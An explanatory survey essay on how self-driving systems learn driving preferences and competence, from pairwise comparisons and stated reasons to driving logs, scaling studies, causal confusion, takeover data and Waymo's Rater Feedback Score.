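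The participants tended to prefer the drives based on their learned weights. This suggests that the learned weights were reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the ten answers made them reasonable, because the ready-made distribution may already have been good and no participant rated a drive based on it alone. Most participants also ended up with very similar weights, which is disappointing for a method meant to personalise a car. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the features and the simulator.

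### Shared taste or coarse features?

Katz, Maleki and colleagues studied this similarity in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, with 15 licensed drivers who each answered 100 questions. The four features were much like Sadigh's, but the researchers chose the pairs of drives differently. They had found that the pairs with the most expected information could be absurd, such as one in which the car either crashed into another vehicle repeatedly or left the road and reversed. Instead, they showed the best drive for each of two sets of weights that were both plausible and clearly different from each other.

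This resembles one of the methods that active querying outperformed in Sadigh's simulation. But a simulated user can compare two absurd drives as easily as two sensible ones, while a real person may have no useful opinion about which absurd drive is better.

With the four features, the best drives for different people were again almost identical. The one exception was for a participant who had often chosen reversing cars, whose best drive began by backing up.

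The participants may simply have wanted the same thing. Nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid crashes, and the scene gave them little else to disagree about, since it contained one other car that always made the same lane change. But the features may also have been too coarse to show any disagreement. The feature for avoiding collisions was

−exp(−(7x² + 3y²))

where x is the sideways distance to the other car and y is the distance along the road, on a scale where neighbouring lanes are 0.17 apart. If a lane is 3.5 metres wide, a car 25 metres straight ahead incurs about 1% of the maximum penalty, and a car 75 metres ahead incurs practically none. At 90 km/h these are gaps of 1 and 3 seconds. A reward function built on this feature can hardly tell a hurried passenger from a cautious one.

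To test the features, Katz and colleagues added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each person's answers. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. The researchers trained the network on 70 answers, used the other 30 to select the best training runs, and tested it on another 75 questions, which were the same for everyone. Adding this feature to the original four improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. The best drives also began to differ between people.

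The remaining participant was the one whose answers the four features had already predicted best. The network gave no improvement for this person, and the drive it produced wasn't safe.

The hand-written features were therefore too coarse, but the participants may still have had much the same taste. The network could have raised accuracy by adding something they all wanted, such as a better penalty for getting close to another car. Most of the networks learned some combination of speed, heading and collision avoidance. One could check for a shared taste by using one person's network to predict another person's answers. If it predicted both people's answers equally well, they would probably share a taste that the four features had missed. Katz and colleagues leave the search for a common learned feature to future work. Some of the variety in the best drives may also be noise from training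 each network on only 70 answers.

### Asking for a reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried to get more out of each question. After choosing a trajectory, the person also names the feature that was most responsible for the choice. The seven features were distance from the lane centre, distance from the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing. The model of the person's reason is another exponential formula:

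P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference in f between the two clips)

The difference is an absolute value, so a person is most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the clips.

Suppose the passenger prefers a 2-second gap to a 1-second gap and gives closeness as the reason. The probability of "cautious" is 0.69 from the choice alone, and the reason raises it to 0.83. It should have stayed at 0.69, because the 1-second clip makes more progress and closeness is the only reason anyone could have for preferring the other one. The formula treats the reason as independent of the choice, so it counts the same evidence twice. Basu and colleagues describe the independence as a design choice and mention an alternative that would allow only reasons consistent with the choice. The problem is smaller with seven features, because several of them may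 favour the chosen clip and the reason then shows which one mattered.

In simulations with up to 40 questions, the program learned faster from comparisons with reasons than from comparisons alone, whether or not the simulated users made mistakes. This advantage shrank if the users were much worse at giving reasons than the program assumed.

Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind, which gave two reward functions per student. In ten new traffic scenes, each student compared the best drives under the two reward functions. They chose the drive learned with reasons 74% of the time. The experiment measured this gain at a fixed number of questions, so it didn't show how far reasons could reduce the number needed. Any percentage reduction in time would be smaller than the reduction in questions, because asking for a reason adds a part to each question.

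Some of the gain may have come from easier comparisons. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated a reliability β of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons in which people also gave a reason. If two clips differ in reward by 0.5, a person picks the better one 69% of the time at the lower β and 94% of the time at the higher β. Basu and colleagues suggest that β was higher because their program chose clips that differed in only a few features when it was also going to ask for a reason. An engineer might get part of the benefit just by choosing such clips.

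People don't always know why they prefer something. In one set of simulations, letting users skip the reason when they were unsure raised the probability the program assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the program's model of users also accounted for skipping, the probability dropped to 0.23, even though the model was more accurate. The researchers suspect that the removal-based score used to choose questions works badly with that kind of user model.

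A comparison can also provide more information if people say how strongly they prefer one trajectory. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the choice with a slider and reports better results in a driving simulation than with plain choices.

### Adding a demonstration

Palan and colleagues tested whether a demonstration can reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. On three simulated tasks, they compared their method, DemPref, in which the questions follow a demonstration, with Sadigh's, which starts without one.

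| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed for the same accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching for a target with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. In the driving task, three demonstrations worked better than one only for about the first ten questions. With the robot arm, three were worse than one, because the demonstrations were of lower quality and the program became too confident in the wrong weights.

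Ranking the options also helped in the simulations. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five. Keeping the demonstration among the options in later questions helped too, especially when the demonstration was poor. With a poor driving demonstration, it took many more than 25 ordinary questions to match the results of ten that included the demonstration.

No person took part in any of these simulations. A program produced the demonstrations by optimising the same hidden weights it used to answer the questions, so the demonstrations and the answers always reflected the same preferences. Even the "low-quality" demonstration was the least helpful of 100 drives optimised this way. In the simulator studies of passengers, by contrast, many people preferred a ride more cautious than their own driving.

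A demonstration can then increase the number of questions the engineer has to ask. If someone drives 1 second behind the lorry but prefers to ride 2 seconds behind it, "cautious" is only about as likely after the drive and three answers as it would be after one answer alone, so the drive adds about two questions. DemPref's simpler formula for demonstrations would give the drive more influence, so it would add nearly four.

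Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, but on a real robot arm rather than a car. Each person trained the arm twice, once using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because the two methods had learned about equally well from a simulated user. Participants thought the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = .02 for each).

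Many of them had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. In several cases, inverse reinforcement learning had put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm didn't reach for the target when the obstacle was closer to it.

The researchers built DemPref on the idea that comparisons are "more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". For driving, the evidence that comparisons are less informative comes from simulated users whose demonstrations matched their answers, while the evidence that they are more accurate comes from people who found a robot arm hard to control. Most drivers can control a car well, so the better reason to distrust their demonstrations is that they may not want to be driven the way they drive. The study with real users also did not test comparisons alone, so it can't show whether the demonstration helped them.

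Sadigh's thesis combines the two sources in another way, using comparisons to check a reward function that has already been learned. This reward function describes the human drivers around an automated car, and the car uses it to predict what they will do. If a person's choices between trajectories contradict the predicted rewards, the size of the contradictions indicates how wrong the reward function may be.

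After 100 answers, Sadigh estimated that the error was likely at most 0.1, but this was far from certain. In a simulated lane change, the automated car stayed safe until the error exceeded 0.11, but at a simulated junction, an error of 0.025 made it unsafe. Sadigh points out that people's answers may differ from how they would drive. Answers are therefore less direct evidence than driving for predicting what other drivers will do.

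### The cost in a person's time

The studies with people were all short, partly because there was so little to learn:

| Study | What each person provided | What the method had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh | 10 comparisons | 5 weights, from a ready-made start |
| Basu and colleagues | 20 comparisons, and 20 more with reasons | 7 weights |
| Palan and colleagues, robot arm | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons, and separately 5 demonstrations | 3 weights |
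| Katz and colleagues | 100 comparisons, and 75 more for testing | 4 weights, then a neural network |

If watching two clips and choosing between them takes 20 seconds, ten questions take a little over three minutes, and the 175 questions in Katz's study take nearly an hour. A commuter whose car records every trip spends no extra time giving demonstrations.

Computing time also matters because the person has to wait while the program designs the next question. In the robot study, each wait was about 45 seconds, or 11 minutes over all 15 questions, and several participants complained. Palan and colleagues estimated that the whole training takes around 30 minutes of a person's time. Basu and colleagues avoided the wait by preparing a pool of 7,000 questions in advance, which works if the pool is likely to contain the useful questions.

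Questions may also get more tiring as the session goes on. Once the program can predict the easy answers, most of the remaining uncertainty is about pairs that the person finds nearly equal. One participant in the robot study already found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons. Tired people presumably make more mistakes, and a program that assumes a constant β will give those mistakes too much weight.

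### From a few weights to a large driving model

A large driving model has far more adjustable numbers than any of these reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues explain that most active methods assume a weighted sum of hand-written features because the calculations become impractical without it. The assumption is quite restrictive. If the gap to the lorry is a feature, a weighted sum can only reward longer or shorter gaps. It can't describe a passenger who prefers 2 seconds to both 1 and 3 unless the engineer adds another suitable feature.

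Neural networks can represent such preferences, but they usually need tens of thousands of comparisons. At 20 seconds each, 20,000 comparisons would take over 100 hours, which no car owner will provide. Katz and colleagues needed far fewer because their network was small, received only four inputs and worked alongside features that already described most of the task. Bıyık and colleagues fit a flexible curve called a Gaussian process, which also needs much less data but still requires a small set of hand-designed features. The people who tested it were teaching a robot to play mini-golf rather than a car to drive.

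Other parts of the methods also depend on the simple setting. Asking for a reason requires features that a passenger can understand, but the quantities inside a large network usually have no names. Sadigh's program can design new trajectories because it has a simple formula for how the car moves and how each movement changes the reward. A model that drives from camera images would need a new, realistic scene for every question. Participants in the driving studies watched simulated cars from outside and didn't feel the braking or cornering, so even their preferences about gaps and speeds might change in a real car.

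Later work has dealt with these limits in different ways. Theiner and colleagues still question individual passengers, but adjust only a cost function. *VL-DPO* trains a whole driving model with a vision-language model as the judge, which avoids taking up people's time but also leaves out the individual's preferences.

An engineer could also combine a large model with a small personal reward function. The model would generate several competent trajectories, and the reward function would choose among them using a few weights learned from ten or twenty answers, so the model wouldn't need retraining for each passenger. But the choice would again depend on hand-written features, and if those can't distinguish a 1-second gap from a 3-second gap, hurried and cautious passengers will get the same ride.

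## Evidence from driving logs and takeovers

A large model has to learn to drive competently before a passenger can choose among its trajectories, and most such models learn this from driving logs. A log records how a car moved and what its sensors detected, often as a by-product of an ordinary trip. Nobody has to label it, because the model learns to predict the driver's next few seconds of driving, which the log already contains.

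Drivers also have more at stake than study participants, who can choose a 1-second gap on a screen without risking a crash if the lorry ahead stops suddenly. Logs also include skills that people can't put into words. Few drivers could explain how they know that an oncoming car is about to give way on a narrow street, but they make that judgement every day, and the recordings show when they decided to go.

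In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car by trial and error with a written reward that only penalised getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The car swerved, accelerated abruptly, and covered only 71% of the distance human drivers covered on the same routes, while a car that copied human driving logs covered 98%. In one test it slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind. The reward had no term for progress. Adding one could have fixed part of the problem, but the engineers would have had to notice each missing term first.

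### Learning from 447,000 hours of driving

Large collections of driving logs can take a lot of human work to produce. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the biggest study of how driving models improve with data, used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. Waymo's safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of its test cars, drove all of it by hand. That is more than 220 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. In the same time, people could make about 80 million comparisons between trajectories at 20 seconds each, although a model would first have to be good enough to produce trajectories worth comparing.

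The researchers filtered the recordings for variety and cut them into 541 million overlapping examples. In each one, the model receives 5 seconds of history and predicts how eight road users, usually including the car itself, will move over the next 11 seconds. It works from a map, the traffic lights and the tracked positions of everything nearby, not from camera images.

They trained 84 models, which had between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers, using seven different amounts of computation. The best prediction loss for an amount of computation C followed the curve

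loss = a × C^b + L∞

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks by the same fraction whenever C grows tenfold. L∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't lower. It may reflect how unpredictable people really are, or just the limits of this dataset and of what the model could see.

For each tenfold increase in computation, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and learned from about 2.8 times as many examples. It was about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same computation, so it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model must see a lot of driving straight ahead to encounter less common manoeuvres.

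The larger models also did better in open-loop tests. These tests measured the distance between the recorded trajectory and the closest of 12 predicted ones, so they didn't penalise a model for also predicting an overtaking manoeuvre that the driver didn't choose.

For the closed-loop tests, the researchers briefly retrained each model to plan for one car along a given route. The model then drove for 30 seconds in a simulator, where some other road users followed their recorded paths and others could react. Every tenth of a second, it generated 128 trajectories and chose one based on how typical it was, with a small bonus for progress. The number of failures fell as computation increased, along a curve much like the one for the loss. Earlier studies often found that models with good open-loop scores didn't drive well in closed-loop tests, but those studies compared models of quite different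 designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale.

A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A car that smoothly overtook a lorry could therefore fail because the safety driver had stayed behind the lorry. The result shows that larger models drive more like Waymo's safety drivers, which is good evidence of competence, but it can't show whether passengers would like the ride.

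Logs also record the driving of everyone near the test car. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on these other road users, the models predicted the test car's movements reasonably well. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two or three miles driven by the safety drivers. A test car on a busy street passes many vehicles, so using their driving could make demonstrations considerably cheaper to collect. The model would then learn from ordinary drivers instead of safety drivers. However, all the observed miles came from traffic around Waymo's cars, and miles recorded in some other way might be less useful.

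### How small errors grow

A car that drifts in closed loop soon reaches situations that are rare in the logs. Few human drivers are ever half a metre off centre and pointing at the next lane. The model's next action will therefore be less reliable than its last, and may take the car further off course.

Mistakes can add up quickly in the worst case, where a model gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. If such a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations, an open-loop test would find an average of 0.3 wrong decisions in 30 seconds, because it returns the car to the recorded path after each decision. In closed loop, the average is 41, because there is a 26% chance of a mistake at some point and every later decision is wrong too. For a one-minute drive, the average rises to 149, so doubling the length of the drive makes the total 3.6 times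 as large.

Lu and colleagues trained two programs to imitate the same 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. One learned in open loop to copy each recorded action. The other drove in a simulator during training and learned to make whole drives resemble the recorded ones, so it had to deal with the consequences of its own errors. In closed-loop tests, the open-loop program hit something or left the road in 4.35% of drives, compared with 2.48% for the other. The programs also differed in other ways, such as how they represented steering and acceleration, so compounding errors may not explain the whole gap. But each test lasted only 10 seconds, which gave errors little time to build up.

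*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports simulated driving tests, in some of which a well-trained program played the human expert. A model that copied 20,000 steps of the expert's ordinary driving reached its destination in 12% of tests. In another experiment, the learner drove and the expert took over only when it predicted a crash, a departure from the road or very slow progress. A model that copied just those corrections, about 2,000 steps in all, succeeded in 42% of tests. The corrections were more useful, with about a tenth as much data, because they began where the learner was about to go wrong.

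An older method called DAgger also collects data this way. The learner drives, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) uses DAgger because a model that only copied had never learned to recover from errors. But engineers can't do this with existing logs, and on a real road they have to let the learner make mistakes.

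### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also predict what a driver does without learning why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the model's input includes the dashboard, the simplest way to predict braking is from the light. This works on all the recordings, including those held out for testing, because the driver's braking turned on the light in each of them. On the road, the light comes on only when the model brakes, so a model that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. A model whose input leaves out the dashboard has to predict braking from other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

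Real cars don't need a dashboard light for this to happen, because a car's recent movement shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly continue doing it. de Haan and colleagues reprint results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two otherwise identical models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of them received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
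|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The collision counts varied so much between runs that their difference could be due to chance, but the distances also suggest that this model drove worse.

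Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a common form of the problem in the CARLA driving simulator and called it the inertia problem. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the log stores ten moments per second, the driver stays still in 299 of those moments and sets off in one. A model that has learned "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 99.7% of those moments, but it may never move again.

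The researchers trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The 10-hour models did best in most conditions, and inertia caused more failures as the amount of data grew. A program with perfect information about the scene produced all the demonstrations, so human error didn't cause these failures. The researchers also added noise to the program's steering and speed so that the data would cover more situations. Requiring the model to predict the car's speed from the image helped, because it made the model rely more on what the image showed. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

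This is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Baniodeh and colleagues found. Codevilla and colleagues recorded all their data in one small simulated town, with a demonstrator that never changed lane or overtook, so more hours of recording mostly repeated situations already in the data. Their models reacted better to common types and colours of car than to rare ones. Baniodeh and colleagues had varied recordings from several cities and gave their models tracked positions instead of images. They also added a bonus for progress when choosing a trajectory, which may have compensated for some inertia.

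Removing the past from the model's input isn't a good general solution, because a single image doesn't show whether the car ahead is braking. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) counts collisions and timeouts in CARLA. In regular traffic, a model given one moment at a time had 53 collisions and 10 timeouts, while a model given several past moments had 11 collisions and 22 timeouts. Including the past made driving much safer but also made the car more likely to wait. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that an engineer can't judge either number alone, because a car that accelerates more readily will stand still less and crash more.

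de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset actually causes the expert's actions. To do this, the engineer either asks an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or lets the car drive and measures how well it does. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that they had tested this only in simplified environments, with a misleading cue added on purpose. It proposes a method for the specific case in which the cue is the previous action, and this method needs only the recordings. An engineer who doesn't know which cue is misleading still needs new evidence, such as an expert's answer or a test drive.

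### Mistakes that nobody recorded

Logs also contain almost no examples of what to avoid. Suppose drivers usually pass a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare. One model plans to pass 50 centimetres farther from the van than they did, and another plans to pass 50 centimetres closer. An imitation loss based on distance from the recorded paths scores both plans equally, although the second car would hit the van.

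Lu and colleagues tried to solve this by combining imitation with the simple safety reward described above. They first trained a classifier to estimate how likely each recorded scene was to cause a collision or near miss for an existing planner, then trained the models on the riskiest 10% of scenes:

| Training method | Failures, riskiest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with human drivers |
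|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the riskiest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes, it had slightly more failures and made less progress. Imitating the logs alone therefore taught ordinary driving about as well as any of these methods, and the reward helped where good examples were scarce.

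The researchers examined 40 failures from each method. Closed-loop imitation clipped another object in 16 of them, compared with 8 for the combined method. This fits the idea that imitation doesn't treat a slight scrape as much worse than a near miss. In 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car after the car left its recorded path. The other vehicles were replaying their logs and couldn't react, so real drivers might have avoided some of those collisions.

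Since 2022, the idea that imitation needs a supplement has become widespread. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many recent projects keep training end-to-end models after imitation. RAD, from 2025, lets a model practise in scenes reconstructed from real logs. World Engine, from 2026, generates dangerous interactions from the logs of a whole fleet, and its developers report improvements in road tests. Both need rewards or artificial demonstrations in addition to the logs.

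The scaling results suggest that imitation can go further than it had in 2022. Baniodeh and colleagues used more than 50 times as many miles as Lu and colleagues, and closed-loop failures were still falling with scale. But they didn't train a model with a safety reward for comparison, and the curve they fitted to the failures levels off. Their study doesn't show whether even more logs could replace the reward in rare, dangerous scenes.

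### What a takeover records

A takeover happens when a person supervising a self-driving car takes control. The log then contains the person's judgement that the car was about to do something wrong, followed by a demonstration of what to do instead. The demonstration starts from a situation that the car's own driving produced, which is rare in ordinary logs.

Ren and colleagues collected takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with ordinary drivers or safety testers at the wheel. At each takeover, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. Filtering left 11,162 recordings, or about 186 hours. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles.

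Copying these recordings directly causes a problem. Four seconds before a takeover, the next 6 seconds of the recording consist of 4 seconds of the car's mistake and 2 seconds of the person's correction. A model that copies them learns to make the mistake first. Ren and colleagues therefore mark the recorded trajectory as negative at every moment when a takeover is less than 6 seconds away, and look for a better one in four steps:

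1. For each recorded moment, collect alternatives. These include the 32 trajectories that the deployed model considered, some random variations on them, and the person's correction moved forward by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds.
2. Train a scoring network. In normal automated driving, and in the human driving after a takeover, it learns to favour the alternative closest to what happened. Before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded trajectory below the alternatives.
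3. In the 6 seconds before each takeover, replace the recorded trajectory with the best alternative, but only if that one scores clearly higher.
4. Retrain the part of the driving model that plans trajectories on the resulting set.

For the negative moments, the scoring network's extra loss is

log(1 + exp(score of the recorded trajectory − average score of the alternatives))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison in which the average alternative was preferred to the recorded trajectory. The driver's intervention shows that the recorded trajectory was bad but not which alternative was better, so the method doesn't have to assume that any particular alternative was good.

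The researchers tested the retrained models on other takeover scenes, reconstructed so that the simulator could produce new camera images as the car moved. These are the percentages of scenes that each model handled successfully:

| Model | All 587 scenes | Another vehicle cuts in | Left turn across oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.9 | 86.9 | 42.6 |
| Trained to copy the takeover recordings | 75.3 | 84.9 | 63.8 |
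| Trained directly to raise the network's score | 77.3 | 88.2 | 70.2 |
| Trained on the replaced trajectories | 81.6 | 92.7 | 72.3 |

Even plain copying helped overall, although it made the car perform slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. Replacing the bad trajectories added about 6 percentage points, or 37 scenes. Ren and colleagues report one result per method, and Codevilla and colleagues found that retraining a model with a different random seed could change its success rate considerably. This variation is probably smaller here, because all the methods started from the same trained model and changed only a small part of it.

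Success mostly meant avoiding other road users, obstacles and kerbs. But people had taken over for many reasons, including the car going the wrong way, so these tests don't show whether they would have let the retrained car continue. The other traffic also followed its recorded movements, as in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

### Extending one correction into the future

If a supervisor takes over early, the car never gets into the dangerous situation, so the log has no example of what to do there. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with predictions. Their simulator shows the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it continues its current action. If the supervisor intervenes, the program records, for each of the first four predicted positions (covering 0.4 seconds), that the person's action is better than the car's.

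Suppose the car is closing in on the lorry and the supervisor brakes. The program predicts four moments, each with a smaller gap than the last, and for each one records that braking is better than continuing. It then trains the model on these comparisons, using a loss like DPO's but without a reference model, and also trains it to copy the supervisor's real corrections.

The number of predicted moments is a compromise. Braking would still be right a second later, but a swerve around a parked car would not, since by then the driver would need to steer back. Cai and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall compared with the human grows at most in proportion to

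√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how imperfectly the model has learned the comparisons, δ_pref how often the comparisons are wrong, and δ_dist how much the situations in them differ from those the learner encounters. Predicting further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving simulator, predicting four moments ahead worked best.

Five students with driving licences and experience of video games trained the models with a gamepad. These are some of the results, including those for two other methods that learn from takeovers:

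| Method | Steps driven by a person | Tests in which the car reached its destination |
|---|---|---|
| Copying ordinary demonstrations | 20,000 | 0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression, which copies corrections | 5,200 | 23% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, which also learns to avoid interventions | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| The human drivers themselves | – | 95% |

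Each session with the new method took about 12 minutes. In separate tests with a program as the expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate fell to 42% without the predicted comparisons and to 4% without copying the real corrections, so the judgements and the demonstrations were both necessary. The method hasn't been tested on real roads, where predictions would be less reliable and a learner's mistakes more serious. It still worked when the predictions had moderate errors, and worked almost as well with a simple predictor that treated all other road users as stationary.

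### Late, needless and missing takeovers

The car keeps moving while a driver notices a problem, decides to act and takes over. When Ren and colleagues shifted corrections earlier by only 0.5 seconds, the retrained model succeeded in 75.3% of scenes. Success rose to 75.9% when they added versions up to 1.5 seconds earlier, and to 81.5% with versions up to 2.5 seconds earlier. This suggests that many drivers reacted late, although the improvement may also have come from giving the scoring network more alternatives to choose from. Corrections can also be shifted too far, since a turn that starts 2 seconds too soon can end on the kerb. Cai and colleagues instead try to prevent late takeovers by showing the supervisor the predicted path.

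Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, perhaps because they distrust the car or want to go another way. Ren and colleagues allow for this by keeping the deployed model's own plans among the alternatives, so the retrained car doesn't have to adopt the person's correction. But their scoring network still learns that the car's driving before a needless takeover was bad. If new owners are more nervous than experienced ones, a car trained on a fleet's logs could learn to avoid good manoeuvres. Cai and colleagues assume that every correction is right, which is more reasonable for their volunteers, who had to complete ten successful runs in a row before the experiment began.

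Missing takeovers are harder to detect because they leave no trace. Ren and colleagues treat automated driving as good unless a takeover follows within 6 seconds. Suppose an automated car settles 1 second behind a lorry. A cautious supervisor would take over 30% of the time and a hurried one 2% of the time. If the two kinds of supervisor are equally common, a takeover raises the probability that the supervisor is cautious from 0.5 to 0.94. One drive without a takeover lowers it only to 0.42, but five such drives lower it to 0.16. This inference is sound if the supervisor was watching the gap each time. If they were looking at their phone, or were uncomfortable but not enough to intervene, the engineer will wrongly conclude that a cautious person is happy with a 1-second gap.

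A takeover also changes the person's role from passenger to driver. The person who drives 1 second behind lorries but prefers to ride 2 seconds behind them might take over when the automated car closes to 1.2 seconds, and then settle at their usual 1 second. The scoring network would learn from this that 1.2 seconds was bad and 1 second was good, which is the opposite of what the person wanted as a passenger.

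## Expert ratings of trajectories in rare road situations

Raters who judge trajectories on a screen never take the wheel, so their judgements can't become demonstrations of their own driving, as they can in a takeover. They can also judge several trajectories for the same moment, while a log contains only the one the car drove. Xu and colleagues at Waymo used trained raters to make such judgements for WOD-E2E, their 2025 dataset of rare situations, such as roadworks during a marathon or someone falling off a scooter in front of the car.

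### Finding rare situations

Most of Waymo's logs are uneventful, so the researchers first had to find situations worth rating. They wrote search rules for categories such as cyclists, cut-ins and debris. One rule matches a vehicle that cuts aggressively into the car's lane, and another matches a large box or broken glass in the car's path. The rules use labels that Waymo's software had added to the logs, such as the positions of other vehicles. The researchers also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for unusual objects. People then reviewed the results and removed scenes of ordinary driving.

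In a case study of recent logs, the rules reduced 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, or about 0.1%. The reviewers kept about 30% of that, roughly 2,000 miles or 0.03% of the original total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a 2025 competition on the dataset, gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.

The finished dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 22.3 hours in total. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total, but Xu and colleagues put it at about 12 hours. The dataset is split into 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Only the validation segments come with public ratings. According to Waymo, these ratings cover a single moment in each segment, and the company withholds the ratings for the test segments, which it uses to score other people's models. Each rated moment has three trajectories,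 so outsiders can see 1,437 rated trajectories.

Because the logs mix human and automated driving, a model that imitates the training segments may be copying Waymo's software part of the time.

### One label from start to finish

Suppose a box falls off the lorry ahead. The label takes four steps:

1. A rater watches the whole recording, works out what the car should do, and marks the critical moment. This is the earliest moment when the problem is visible, but the car should already have started to react, for example by braking. The rater also notes the reason for the choice.
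2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three of these. At least one must be good driving, and the others should show different kinds of behaviour, which may be worse.
4. The rater scores all three. Each starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

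For the box, the scores might look like this:

| Trajectory | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down and passes the box in the free lane | None | 10 |
| Stops well short of the box although the next lane is free | Needless braking (1), inefficiency (1) | 8 |
| Carries on, then swerves late and narrowly misses another car | Safety (2), reaction time (2) | 6 |

Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory. That is too high for a late swerve with a near miss. Raters can lower the score, because the rubric allows further deductions when a trajectory has several faults at once. But it doesn't mention further deductions for a single fault. Read literally, the rubric deducts 2 points from a trajectory that hits something but is otherwise good, the same as for the needless stop. Raters probably don't apply the rule so literally.

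Earlier, Knox and colleagues found no principled way to convert metres of gap and minutes of delay into a common unit. Someone at Waymo still chose a conversion for the rubric that the raters apply, in which one safety fault lowers the score as much as two minor ones.

*DriveCritic* objected that without a published rubric, nobody could know what separates a 7 from an 8. The rubric in the WOD-E2E paper partly answers this objection by giving raters a common scale. But an 8 can still mean either one near miss or two minor faults, so an engineer who sees only the score doesn't know what to fix.

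### The Rater Feedback Score

A new model will almost never produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives the model's trajectory the score of a rated one nearby, and reduces that score if the two are too far apart. It checks the distance at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. At each check, a rated trajectory with score s contributes

s × 0.1^E, where E = max(max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat) − 1, 0)

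Δ_long is the distance between the two positions along the road, and Δ_lat is the sideways distance. The two τ's are the permitted errors, which mark out a rectangle around the rated position called the trust region. Inside it, E is zero and the model gets the full score. At speeds of 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, the limits are:

| | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Along the road | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |
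| Sideways | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |

At lower speeds, the limits are multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6, where v is the initial speed of the rated trajectory in m/s. Below 1.4 m/s, they are half the values in the table. Waymo explains that the limits along the road are generous because it's hard to judge depth from camera images.

At each check, the model's score is the highest of the three contributions. RFS is the average of the two scores, with a minimum of 4.

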